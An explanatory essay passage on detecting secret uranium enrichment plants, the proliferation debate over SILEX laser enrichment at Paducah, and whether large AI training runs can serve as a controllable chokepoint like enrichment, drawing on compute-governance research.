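The network that monitors the nuclear test ban treaty needs only about 40 stations to detect radioactive xenon anywhere in the world, because the air contains little of it. But Schoeppner estimates that a krypton network for Europe alone would need hundreds of stations. The International Panel on Fissile Materials puts the cost of each at about $1 million to build and $100,000 to $500,000 a year to run.

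Schoeppner proposes taking air samples at random places instead. A plant that separates one significant quantity a month leaves a detectable plume averaging about 23,000 square kilometres. In a search area of 10 million square kilometres, about the size of the United States:

Chance that one sample falls in the plume = 23,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.23%

A 90 percent chance of at least one detection would require about 1,000 samples, or 33 a day to find the plant within the month. Schoeppner puts the number at about 50 a day for a region where the background fluctuates moderately. The same number of samples would give only a 50 percent chance of finding a plant that separates one significant quantity a year, because its plume is much smaller. Raising that chance to 90 percent would take about 150 samples a day.

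Fifty samples a day for a single region is about 18,000 a year. In 2007 the IAEA was analysing 800 to 1,000 environmental samples a year worldwide. The method is technically possible, but would need a far larger programme than governments have so far been willing to pay for.

Releases from civil reprocessing make secret plants harder to find. Schoeppner thought random sampling was virtually impossible in Europe because of the French and British plants. Only the French ones still run. If all such releases stopped, the number of samples needed would fall by about 90 percent after 30 years. Selling a reprocessing plant therefore makes secret plants elsewhere slightly harder to find, even if the buyer never misuses the plant.

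Krypton-85 is more useful for checking that a known plant has stopped. Two or three nearby stations downwind would be enough at Dimona in Israel or Yongbyon in North Korea. Schoeppner calculates that gas from Yongbyon would rarely be detectable outside North Korea, but that a detector in Pyongyang, about 100 kilometres away, would detect it on about 15 percent of the days when the plant was releasing gas. In the 1990s, Russian intelligence installed CIA-supplied equipment in the Russian embassy in Pyongyang, probably for this purpose.

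### Searching for the uranium gas

Kemp suggested looking for secret conversion plants instead of secret centrifuge plants. Conversion plants make the uranium hexafluoride that centrifuges need. The IAEA can check how much the declared ones produce, so a state with secret centrifuges would probably need a secret conversion plant too. Conversion plants also leak more than centrifuge plants because they work above atmospheric pressure. When the gas escapes, it reacts with moisture to form particles of uranyl fluoride. Natural uranium dust is everywhere, but it does not normally take this form.

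Kemp used weather records from Texas to model a plant that made enough uranium hexafluoride for one bomb a year and leaked about 10 grams a day. At 200 to 300 kilometres from the plant, uranyl fluoride from the leak would make up about one part in a billion of the dust in city air. Laboratories can detect many substances at that concentration, but Kemp could not identify a method certain to work for uranyl fluoride.

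The leak rate is also uncertain. Kemp took it from an American plant of the 1960s, reasoning that a new secret programme might build something similar. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates a rate about 70 times lower for a modern plant handling the same amount of uranium, which would greatly shorten the range. Ten years later, the idea had not become a working system. MIT News reported in 2018 that Kemp still hoped to develop detectors cheap enough to place around a country.

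In a wider review of the field, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, Kemp (2016) found that nobody had deployed a robust detection system and concluded that verifying agreements over the long term would have to rely on other methods.

### What inspectors and intelligence agencies use

The IAEA's best technical tool, environmental sampling, works at very close range. Inspectors wipe a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory examines the particles it picks up. The mix of isotopes shows how enriched the uranium is, and the laboratory can sometimes also tell how old the material is. The agency first used this method in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

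Particles travel on clothes and equipment, so a swipe sample taken at one site can reveal work at another. This also makes results harder to interpret, because a particle of highly enriched uranium may have arrived on a second-hand machine.

Inspectors can take swipes only where they can go, so finding a hidden plant this way depends heavily on the access to undeclared places that the Additional Protocol gives them. The protocol also lets the IAEA sample air, water and soil over wide areas, but only if its Board approves the procedures. As of 2007, the agency had never used this power.

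Satellite images are good for tracking construction, demolition and traffic at a known site, but much less useful for finding a centrifuge plant, which can look like any other industrial building. Analysts usually need some other clue about where to look.

A state's attempted purchases can provide clues to a hidden plant, because a refused export licence or a seized cargo can show what the state is trying to build. Export controls therefore help with detection even when they fail to stop a purchase. But the evidence is easy to misread. In 2002 the American government said aluminium tubes ordered by Iraq were for centrifuges. The IAEA judged they were more likely for rockets, and after the 2003 invasion American investigators found no revived centrifuge programme. If nearly all states can build basic centrifuges without controlled goods, as Kemp has argued, purchases will also become a less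 reliable clue.

Spies, defectors and intercepted messages can reveal what sensors cannot, such as the purpose of a building. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, said in 2004 that the agency's spies had penetrated the Khan network. But intercepts can also mislead. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, played the UN Security Council recordings of Iraqi officers as evidence that Iraq was hiding banned weapons, but the stocks he described did not exist. The IAEA has no spies and depends on what its member states choose to share, so it has to judge information from governments that may want it to reach a particular conclusion.

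### How the known plants came to light

Iraq's enrichment programme went unrecognised for years. It relied mainly on calutrons, which thermal imaging can in principle detect, but American intelligence did not understand the purpose of the main plant, at Tarmiya, before the Gulf War. A defector described the programme in 1991. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, and Iraq admitted the programme in July.

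Iraq had also been working on centrifuges since 1987, with help from German engineers. It handed over many more documents on its weapons work in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the programme, defected to Jordan. By then inspectors had spent four years in Iraq with far wider powers than any normal safeguards agreement gives.

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an Iranian exile group, made the plant at Natanz public at a press conference in Washington in August 2002. The source of its information is still disputed, and American intelligence reportedly already knew of the site. Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two centrifuge plants there, after keeping its programme secret for more than 15 years.

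Inspectors then learned much from swipe samples that the exiles had not revealed. They found particles of highly enriched uranium, and Iran acknowledged that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002. The IAEA later concluded that most of these particles had probably arrived on parts from Pakistan, so the samples had helped to expose Iran's supplier as well as its experiments.

Fordow is the best example of early warning. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that the plant was inside a mountain near Qom, and American officials said they had followed the project for years. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power reactor. Western officials believed Iran had written only because it knew the plant had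 been discovered, while Iran said it had declared the plant earlier than its agreement required. The public announcement came more than two years before Fordow began enriching. Officials have not said how much of their information came from satellites, agents or intercepts.

By 2002 the United States had evidence of North Korea's purchases, but the plant stayed hidden. According to Wood and colleagues, investigators had reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on North Korean documents by July 2008, yet no evidence of a plant had emerged. In November 2010 North Korea showed one to visiting American scientists, including Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos. His hosts said it held 2,000 centrifuges. The plant was at Yongbyon, one of the most closely photographed nuclear sites in the world. Once analysts knew which building it was in, they could watch on satellite images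 as North Korea doubled the building's size.

In the public record of all four cases, the first disclosure came from an informant, an intelligence service or the state itself. Sampling and satellites mainly confirmed what was there and added detail. The record may understate the role of technology, since governments keep their best methods secret, and it leaves out any plant that nobody has found. Still, it is consistent with the physics of centrifuges. A supplier that withholds centrifuges cannot count on sensors to reveal a state that builds its own. Intelligence may come early, as at Fordow, or only after many years, as in Iraq.

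### The uninspected plant at Isfahan

Iran declared its newest known enrichment plant, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel's bombing campaign began that morning. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was among the targets, though a senior diplomat told Reuters that its location and condition were still unknown.

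In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the agency wrote that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The agency was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not let it inspect the plant or see the design plans.

Iran's stated reason is the war. In September it told the IAEA that expecting normal inspections under continuous aggression was "irrational" and "materially impracticable", according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), a report from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV. The danger to inspectors at a site that has already been bombed is real, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the design plans, which the IAEA could read in Vienna. Iran may fear, however, that the plans would help an attacker.

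Satellites can show vehicles at the tunnel entrances, but not whether there are centrifuges inside or whether any are running. Inspectors with access could answer much of this in a short visit, and swipe samples could show whether uranium had been enriched there. Until they visit, the agency cannot rule out a working plant, and it also cannot find the country's stock of highly enriched uranium.

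## Laser enrichment

Suppliers can withhold enrichment because it is a separable step, a narrow stage that a uranium bomb programme must pass through but that most peaceful users don't need to own. A new process leaves the step in place but can make it cheaper, smaller or harder to detect, as efficiency gains may do for AI training. Centrifuges did this when they replaced diffusion plants. Laser enrichment may do it again, and an American company now has a licence to use it on a commercial scale.

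### How it works

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 absorb slightly different colours of light. A precisely tuned laser can therefore give energy to one isotope while leaving the other almost untouched, so the plant can separate the two. Atomic methods use a vapour of uranium metal, while molecular methods use a uranium compound, usually the hexafluoride gas that centrifuges use.

The prospect of enriching uranium in far fewer stages attracted governments from the 1970s onwards. Snyder (2016), in *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology*, writes that efforts to make first the atomic and then the molecular method pay have had limited success. The United States worked on the atomic method for more than two decades before the company that was to commercialise it gave up in 1999, and France ended its own programme a few years later. Iraq once had a secret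 laser programme, according to The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*

### South Korea and Iran

In 2000, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute secretly enriched uranium by the atomic method. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that they started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium and made about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of 10.2 percent and a peak of 77 percent. The peak is well into the HEU range, but one significant quantity of HEU contains more than a million times as much uranium-235 as they produced.

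South Korea twice refused inspectors' requests to visit the institute's laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003, and said its laser research used no nuclear material. It disclosed the experiments in August 2004, in its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, which had taken effect that February. The government said it had learned of them only in June and that nobody above the institute's president had authorised them. A diplomat quoted in Arms Control Association's *IAEA* thought more senior officials had probably known, because the work involved 14 government scientists and expensive equipment. The IAEA's Board expressed "serious concern" but did not refer South Korea to the Security Council.

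Iran tried for much longer, signing laser enrichment contracts with four foreign suppliers between 1975 and 1998, according to the IAEA (2004). Its best results came from a laboratory in Tehran, which produced milligrams of uranium enriched to an average of up to 8 percent. The equipment there worked fairly well until 1994, when the foreign scientists finished their work and left. After that, constant technical problems prevented further success. A later pilot plant at Lashkar Ab'ad reached about 0.8 percent, barely above the natural level.

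Export controls helped limit Iran's laser enrichment programme. The supplier of the pilot plant could not get licences for some of the equipment, so Iran received only part of what it had ordered. IAEA experts concluded that the complete system could have produced highly enriched uranium (HEU). Iran hid the programme until October 2003 and dismantled the pilot plant before letting inspectors visit. *Focusing on Iran's Laser Enrichment Program* (Ferguson and Boureston, 2004) suggests that Iran chose centrifuges because they had a proven record and A. Q. Khan's network could supply them, and that it may have kept lasers as a backup.

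Both countries showed that a state can enrich a little uranium with lasers without being able to make a useful amount. Their failures are less informative about the process GLE now plans to use, because that process is molecular and their enrichment experiments used the atomic method.

### SILEX and the Paducah plant

The Australian company Silex Systems invented the laser enrichment process SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation). The American government assessed its proliferation risk in 1999 before allowing the technology into the United States. General Electric and Hitachi originally backed Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), which was formed in 2007 to commercialise SILEX. In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, approved a GLE plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, but GLE never built it. *SILEX*, a commentary from the Washington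 research institute CSIS, attributes this to low uranium prices.

General Electric and Hitachi have since left. Silex Systems now owns 51 percent of GLE, and the Canadian uranium company Cameco owns the rest, according to World Nuclear News' *Cameco in offtake agreement for US laser enrichment plant* (2026). The project revived when the Department of Energy offered GLE depleted uranium from the old diffusion plant at Paducah, Kentucky, where more than 200,000 tonnes are stored. GLE expects to turn this into about 70,000 tonnes of material equivalent to natural uranium over the new plant's lifetime. CSIS says that doing this with centrifuges would not be economical.

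In 2025 GLE completed a large demonstration at its test facility in Wilmington. GLE says the technology has reached level 6 on a nine-level readiness scale, where the top level means proven in regular operation. CSIS notes that there has been little independent verification of GLE's claims about energy use and flexibility.

The NRC licensed the Paducah plant on 30 November 2026, after a 16-month review. The licence allows up to 6 million SWU a year, somewhat less than France's Georges Besse II but more than the 4.8 million that all American plants now produce. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the plant could enrich uranium to up to 8 percent. Cameco has agreed to buy everything the plant makes. The Department of Energy has given GLE some funding, but it has committed billions of dollars to enrichment projects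 led by three other companies.

GLE has begun preparing the site and aims to start commercial operation by 2030, but it has not made a final decision to invest. The new licence does not guarantee that GLE will build at Paducah, since the Wilmington plant was also licensed but never built.

### Whether a laser plant would be harder to find

Critics fear that a laser plant would be so small and use so little power that a state could easily hide it. Snyder modelled a laser process that may resemble SILEX. NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* cites a 2016 estimate that a plant making about 30 kilograms (roughly one significant quantity) of weapon-grade uranium a year could be smaller than a basketball court.

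NTI contrasts this with commercial centrifuge plants, which often cover tens of thousands of square metres. A fairer comparison is with a secret centrifuge plant of the same output, which Kemp estimated would fit in a school cafeteria. On these figures, a secret laser plant would be little or no smaller than a secret centrifuge plant.

The NRC made a similar mistake in the other direction when it treated the size of a commercial plant as a guide to how easily a state could hide a small one. It argued in 2013 that the Wilmington plant would be easy to see because it needed nearly 100 acres and a main building of about 600,000 square feet, parts of it 160 feet high. But a state could make one significant quantity a year with less than a thousandth of the capacity licensed at Paducah.

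Power use probably matters less for detection than either side suggests. GLE says SILEX needs less electricity than centrifuges, while the NRC expected the Wilmington plant to use about the same amount. Thermal images already cannot identify a centrifuge plant, so using even less power would make little difference to detection.

A more serious concern is that suspicious orders for a laser plant would be harder to recognise than those for a centrifuge plant. Centrifuges need some specialised materials that exporters watch closely, but many of the lasers and optical parts in a laser plant are also used in medicine, research and manufacturing. SILEX uses uranium hexafluoride, however, so a state with a secret plant would still need a source of that gas.

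Much of this debate depends on performance data that GLE and the government keep secret, partly to protect the business and partly to prevent proliferation.

| Claim | Public basis | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| A commercial plant would be a third to a half smaller than a centrifuge plant | NRC figures for the Wilmington design | How the comparison changes for a small plant |
| It would use less electricity | GLE's own statements | Measured energy use |
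| A plant for one bomb a year could be smaller than a basketball court | The 2016 estimate cited by NTI | Whether SILEX performs as the estimate assumes |
| A plant would have signatures that inspectors could detect | Statements by GLE and the NRC | What the signatures are |
| The technology is very hard to master | Decades of failed programmes, including Iran's | How hard SILEX itself would be to reproduce |

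The claim about signatures is the hardest to judge. According to The National Interest, a GLE official said in 2010 that SILEX plants would be detectable but did not say how. The secrecy may be justified, since naming a signature could help a state hide it, but it also keeps outsiders from checking the official's claim.

### Whether other countries would copy it

In September 2009 eight arms control specialists, including Pomper and Acton, wrote to the NRC about the planned Wilmington plant. They warned in *Comment on General Electric-Hitachi Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) Laser Enrichment Facility EIS* (2009) that if the United States treated laser enrichment as commercially viable, it would strongly encourage other states to develop it. Snyder, quoted in Laser Focus World's *SILEX laser uranium enrichment technology may create new nuclear-proliferation risks* (2016), makes the same prediction,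 pointing out that diffusion and centrifuge enrichment both spread.

The main reply is that few states could make laser enrichment work. A 2001 article from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience*, said that the atomic method "was regarded as too difficult" for a typical middle-income country seeking weapons. NTI also expects that getting powerful enough lasers would remain a barrier for many states. According to The National Interest, laser processes may not suit the production of HEU in quantity. Centrifuges are also already an easier option for a government that wants a secret plant.

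The argument that laser enrichment is too difficult is persuasive for now. Iran had both lasers and centrifuges as options and got its enriched uranium from centrifuges. But the argument will weaken if the Paducah laser project succeeds, because much of the evidence for it comes from failed programmes. The same argument about centrifuges weakened between Union Carbide's study of 1960 and the founding of Urenco in 1971.

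Khan's trade in stolen centrifuge designs suggests that how well GLE guards its technology may matter as much as whether it makes money, which complicates Snyder's comparison. CSIS is most concerned about technically capable states with nuclear programmes, and considers laser enrichment far beyond the abilities of terrorist groups.

Export rules may also need updating. CSIS wants tighter licensing of the relevant lasers and optics, and NTI suggests requiring states to declare more of their laser work to the IAEA. The suppliers' 2011 black-box condition was aimed at methods that had worked on a significant scale by the end of 2008, and no laser process had done so. One person also argued to the NRC that laser plants are poorly suited to black-box sales.

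### The physicists' petition

In November 2010 the American Physical Society petitioned the NRC for a rule requiring every applicant for an enrichment or reprocessing licence to assess the proliferation risks of the proposed plant, including whether someone could build a similar one undetected. GLE had already commissioned such an assessment of its own plant, and the society took this as evidence that assessments need not be slow or expensive, or reveal secrets.

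The NRC received 2,389 responses. Most were identical emails supporting the petition, and only two of the separate letters opposed it. The NRC licensed the Wilmington plant in September 2012 with the petition still pending, and rejected the petition the following June.

*Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) gives the NRC's reasons for not requiring companies to assess proliferation risk when they apply for a licence. The NRC said that companies have no access to intelligence and so could not produce a useful assessment. It considered its existing rules on security, secrecy and accounting for material sufficient, and said it knew of no enrichment technology too small or efficient to detect. It also said that the President, Congress and the State Department were responsible for judging whether a licence might encourage other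 countries to pursue enrichment, and that it would not consider this when licensing a plant.

The point about intelligence is fair, but the society had already suggested that the NRC could review each assessment with other agencies. The NRC's rules also deal mainly with theft and misuse at American plants. They do little about a foreign government that sees a laser plant succeed and builds its own. The NRC cited the 1999 assessment, but the government made it to decide whether Australia could share the technology with the United States, more than a decade before GLE had a licence for a commercial plant.

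Opponents also questioned whether the benefits were worth the risk. UC Irvine's *Laser-based uranium enrichment risky* reports an opinion piece's calculation that laser enrichment would save American households no more than about $2 a month. The coming ban on Russian uranium has since given the United States a stronger reason to build enrichment plants, although centrifuges could supply most of what it needs. The best argument for using lasers in particular is the depleted uranium at Paducah.

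The NRC's review of the Paducah plant covered safety, security and the environment, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Licenses World's First Commercial Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Kentucky* (2026). CSIS still calls for a comprehensive public assessment of the proliferation risk because much of the debate relies on old studies of earlier laser methods.

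## Large AI training runs compared with enrichment

The history of enrichment and reprocessing suggests six tests for a separable step. Enrichment itself passes only some of them.

| Test | How enrichment does |
|---|---|
| Dangerous use must pass through the step | Yes for a uranium bomb, though plutonium offers another route |
| Most peaceful users need not own it | Yes, because they can buy enriched fuel |
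| Its dangerous output differs measurably from its peaceful output | Yes, in the share of uranium-235 |
| It is hard to build | Diffusion plants were; basic centrifuges are much less so |
| It is visible | Diffusion plants were; small centrifuge plants hardly are |
| Nobody can copy its product | Yes, because each bomb needs its own material |

Suppliers have withheld enrichment for about fifty years even though it does poorly on two tests, so an AI equivalent would not need to do well on every test either. The candidate with the most support is the large training run, in which thousands of specialised chips produce a model's weights.

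### The analogy, its authors and its critics

The best-known version of this comparison is in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024). They liken making chips to mining and milling uranium, and training a model on the chips to enrichment, since a developer can train a model to a lower or higher level of ability. They admit that the fit is loose, because chips process data, whereas uranium is itself processed. They suggest a closer match, in which each chip corresponds to a centrifuge and the data centre to the enrichment plant.

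People who want to govern AI by controlling chips prefer this approach because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy once published. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and owners can refuse to share, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

Belfield, one of the co-authors, took the idea further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), which proposes an International AI Agency to set standards and monitor compliance. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency found compliant. This resembles the nuclear suppliers' trigger list more than their restraint on enrichment plants, because any state that accepted the conditions could buy the chips.

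Such a treaty would depend on verification. Mauricio Baker studied how nuclear arms control agreements handled it and concluded in 2023 that the problems for AI might be manageable. Governments would have to focus on things they can check, such as chips, and develop the methods and institutions in advance.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews Baker's study and 42 other works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead the field and that governments disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ, because we also learn something by finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair defence of the comparison, but it doesn't settle whether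 training can be withheld as enrichment has been.

### Who has to carry out a training run

Somebody has to complete a large training run before a leading model can exist, but anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can misuse the model without repeating the training. A uranium bomb programme can skip enrichment only if it obtains uranium that is already enriched, and because uranium can't be copied, the programme gets only the amount it takes.

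Some dangerous models may not need a large training run. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used fewer than 10²³ FLOP, about a hundredth as much as a general model such as GPT-4. Sastry and colleagues worry that later models trained on biological data could help someone identify new pathogens, and they accept that controls on large-scale computing would not reliably cover models this small.

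Training meets the second test much better, because hardly anyone who uses AI needs to train a large model, just as hardly any electricity company needs to enrich uranium. Belfield expects that rules for the largest runs would apply to only five to ten companies. In 2024, renting enough computing power for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost at least $100 million.

Developers use the same chips to train AI models and to run them. Google estimated that running models took 60 percent of the energy it spent on machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and Nvidia estimated that running models made up 80 to 90 percent of machine learning work. Suppliers could refuse to sell a country centrifuges without depriving it of nuclear electricity, but refusing to sell it AI chips makes it harder for the country to run AI as well as to train it. To withhold only training, governments would have to allow the chip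 sales and then check how the owners use the chips.

The controls could at least exclude ordinary computers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

### No weapon-grade level

Enrichment has a physical scale with bomb material at one end, and instruments can measure where a plant's product falls on it. Most power companies have no use for more highly enriched uranium, so a limit on enrichment does little to hinder them.

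A training run produces one model for both good and harmful uses. The chemistry knowledge that helps a student also helps someone who wants to make a poison. More training compute generally makes a model more useful to both, and peaceful users want the most capable model as much as anyone else does. An inspector who knew exactly how much compute a run had used could estimate the model's general ability, but could not tell from that figure whether the model was dangerous, the way an enrichment level shows whether uranium is weapons-grade. Even the estimate would be rough, because performance on a particular task can improve suddenly and unexpectedly as compute increases.

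The most important difference between the two cases is that a large training run is not necessarily a dangerous one. Lawmakers have nonetheless used thresholds such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models need extra scrutiny. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a worldwide mechanism for pausing runs above a threshold. It defends compute as an indirect measure of risk, partly because tests of finished models cannot reveal dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

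The 20 percent line between LEU and HEU is also partly a convention, and a cautious government might accept a rough line for AI. But the physics behind the 20 percent line does not change, whereas Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that better training methods would soon make any fixed compute threshold outdated. They suggest that an expert panel revise the threshold regularly.

### How fast the required compute falls

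Making one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium takes as much separative work today as it did in 1945. Centrifuges made each unit of that work cheaper but did not reduce the number of units needed. In AI, better chips make each calculation cheaper, and better algorithms and data also reduce the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability.

Researchers disagree widely about how fast the compute needed for a given performance is falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that this compute halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The estimate is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months.

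More recent estimates are higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. If the separative work needed for a significant quantity fell that fast, it would drop from 5,360 SWU to about 5 SWU in three years. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours restrictions on AI development, estimates about 60 times a year.

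The usual method is to find the first model that reached a given level of ability, then look for later models that reached it with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method and finds that the results vary greatly. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and a trend may rest on just a few models. Epoch AI adds that the figures do not fully capture improvements made after the main training run, which have become much more important.

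Some of the measured gains may also be unavailable to people with few chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes in model design and training that help more in larger runs. In its experiments, a modern design was about 6 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds at larger scales, developers with huge data centres benefit most from new methods, and small developers catch up more slowly than the headline rates imply. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions extend to runs 100,000 times larger.

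Small developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger, finished one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance using 3 percent of the training compute. By contrast, one state's HEU does not reduce the enrichment work another state must do.

### Chip supply as a chokepoint

Advanced chips are much harder to make than basic centrifuges. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. To print the tiny patterns on a chip, TSMC depended on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the main kind used for AI. By comparison, each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has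 between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

A small group of governments, which Belfield lists as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, could therefore control the supply. The lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so AI's chokepoint is stronger than the nuclear one on this test.

Belfield adds that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation soon falls behind the next. A company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying, so suppliers keep their leverage after the first sale. But this argument applies only to buyers who want to match the leaders. Old chips still work, and as the compute needed for a given ability falls, the same chips can train more capable models each year.

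Suppliers also have not kept the chips from all rivals. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Stewart (2026), in the same publication, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, despite American export rules. China is still more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply. But Sastry and colleagues warn that refusing to sell chips gives a country a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, much as Brazil and Pakistan turned to their own centrifuges.

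### Visible buildings, hidden work

A large AI data centre is easier to find than a centrifuge plant because it uses more power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip in 2024, uses more than 25 megawatts before cooling, while Union Carbide expected a small centrifuge plant to need about 4 megawatts. Belfield calculates that the largest training run feasible in 2030 might need 5,000 megawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

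Recent evidence supports the claim that large sites are visible. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, finds that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat and that electricity use roughly indicates their computing power.

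Seeing a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Ansari points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Software can do better if the operator cooperates. In one test, it identified AI training correctly 95 percent of the time from measurements such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested whether it would still work if the operator disguised the training.

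Smaller runs are also harder to spot. BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training, far less than even the small centrifuge plant. As the compute needed for a given ability falls, more runs will fit in buildings that attract no attention, just as enrichment did after centrifuges replaced diffusion.

For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises governments to track the chips instead of relying on detecting secret data centres. Chips are not radioactive, so border detectors cannot find them as they can some nuclear material. Inspectors would depend on serial numbers, sales records and visits. Barnett thinks it is considerably easier to follow new chips from the few factories that make them than to find those already sold. The number to follow is growing quickly. According to Bogaart and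 colleagues, the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

Meters built into chips could eventually record how much computation the chips do. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware and another four years to deploy it widely. By then, chip production may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to require the meters. Ansari argues that the meters would not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering left evidence. IAEA seals work the same way.

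### Reasoning at run time

A rule based on training also depends on most of a model's ability coming from training. Since 2024 developers have increasingly built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Letting a model reason for longer uses more computing power each time it runs but adds nothing to the training compute.

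Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for the trade. Each tenfold increase in computing power at run time is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP gets 10,000 times its normal run-time computing power, then

Equivalent training compute = 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) ≈ 10²⁷ FLOP

The model was below both legal thresholds when its developer finished it, but it performs like a model well above them. This is like a buyer receiving reactor fuel and doing the rest of the enrichment itself.

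Longer reasoning helps most with tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics and programming, and many methods stop improving after a point. The user also has to pay for the extra computing power each time they use it, whereas enriched uranium stays enriched. Barnett suggests that if dangerous results require enough computing power, only large data centres could supply it, and governments might already be monitoring those.

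However, Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. At that rate, a result that costs $10,000 today would cost $1 in about three and a half years.

Reinforcement learning is less of a problem for the rule, because it happens before release and regulators can count it as training. Developers can also use a reasoning model's best answers to train its successor, then repeat the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, by playing against itself using a search through possible moves and learning to predict the moves the search selected. If developers put most of their new computing power into this kind of training, large runs would remain important.

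Ansari (2026) concludes in *Beyond Training* that training thresholds still help identify models that deserve attention but cannot be the whole of regulation. Developers can also make a model more capable by connecting it to software tools, or compress it until it runs on consumer hardware. Ord considers a lower threshold for models trained to make good use of extra reasoning, but notes that this would complicate a rule whose main attraction was its simplicity.

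### How much time a leaky chokepoint buys

Defenders of controls on computing power accept most of these weaknesses. Sastry and colleagues write that the controls may affect when and to whom a dangerous ability spreads more than whether it spreads. Nuclear suppliers likewise delayed programmes they could not stop. Governments could use the delay to prepare, for instance by having the most advanced models find and fix vulnerabilities before others can exploit them.

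A simple calculation gives an idea of the delay. Suppose a developer always has the same fraction of the compute that the leader used for a particular model, and has to wait for better methods to make up the difference:

Delay in years = log(leader's compute / developer's compute) / log(yearly fall in compute needed)

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay with 1/100 of the leader's compute | Delay with 1/1,000 |
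|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times (Ho and colleagues) | 4.6 years | 7 years |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60 times (*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*) | 13 months | 20 months |

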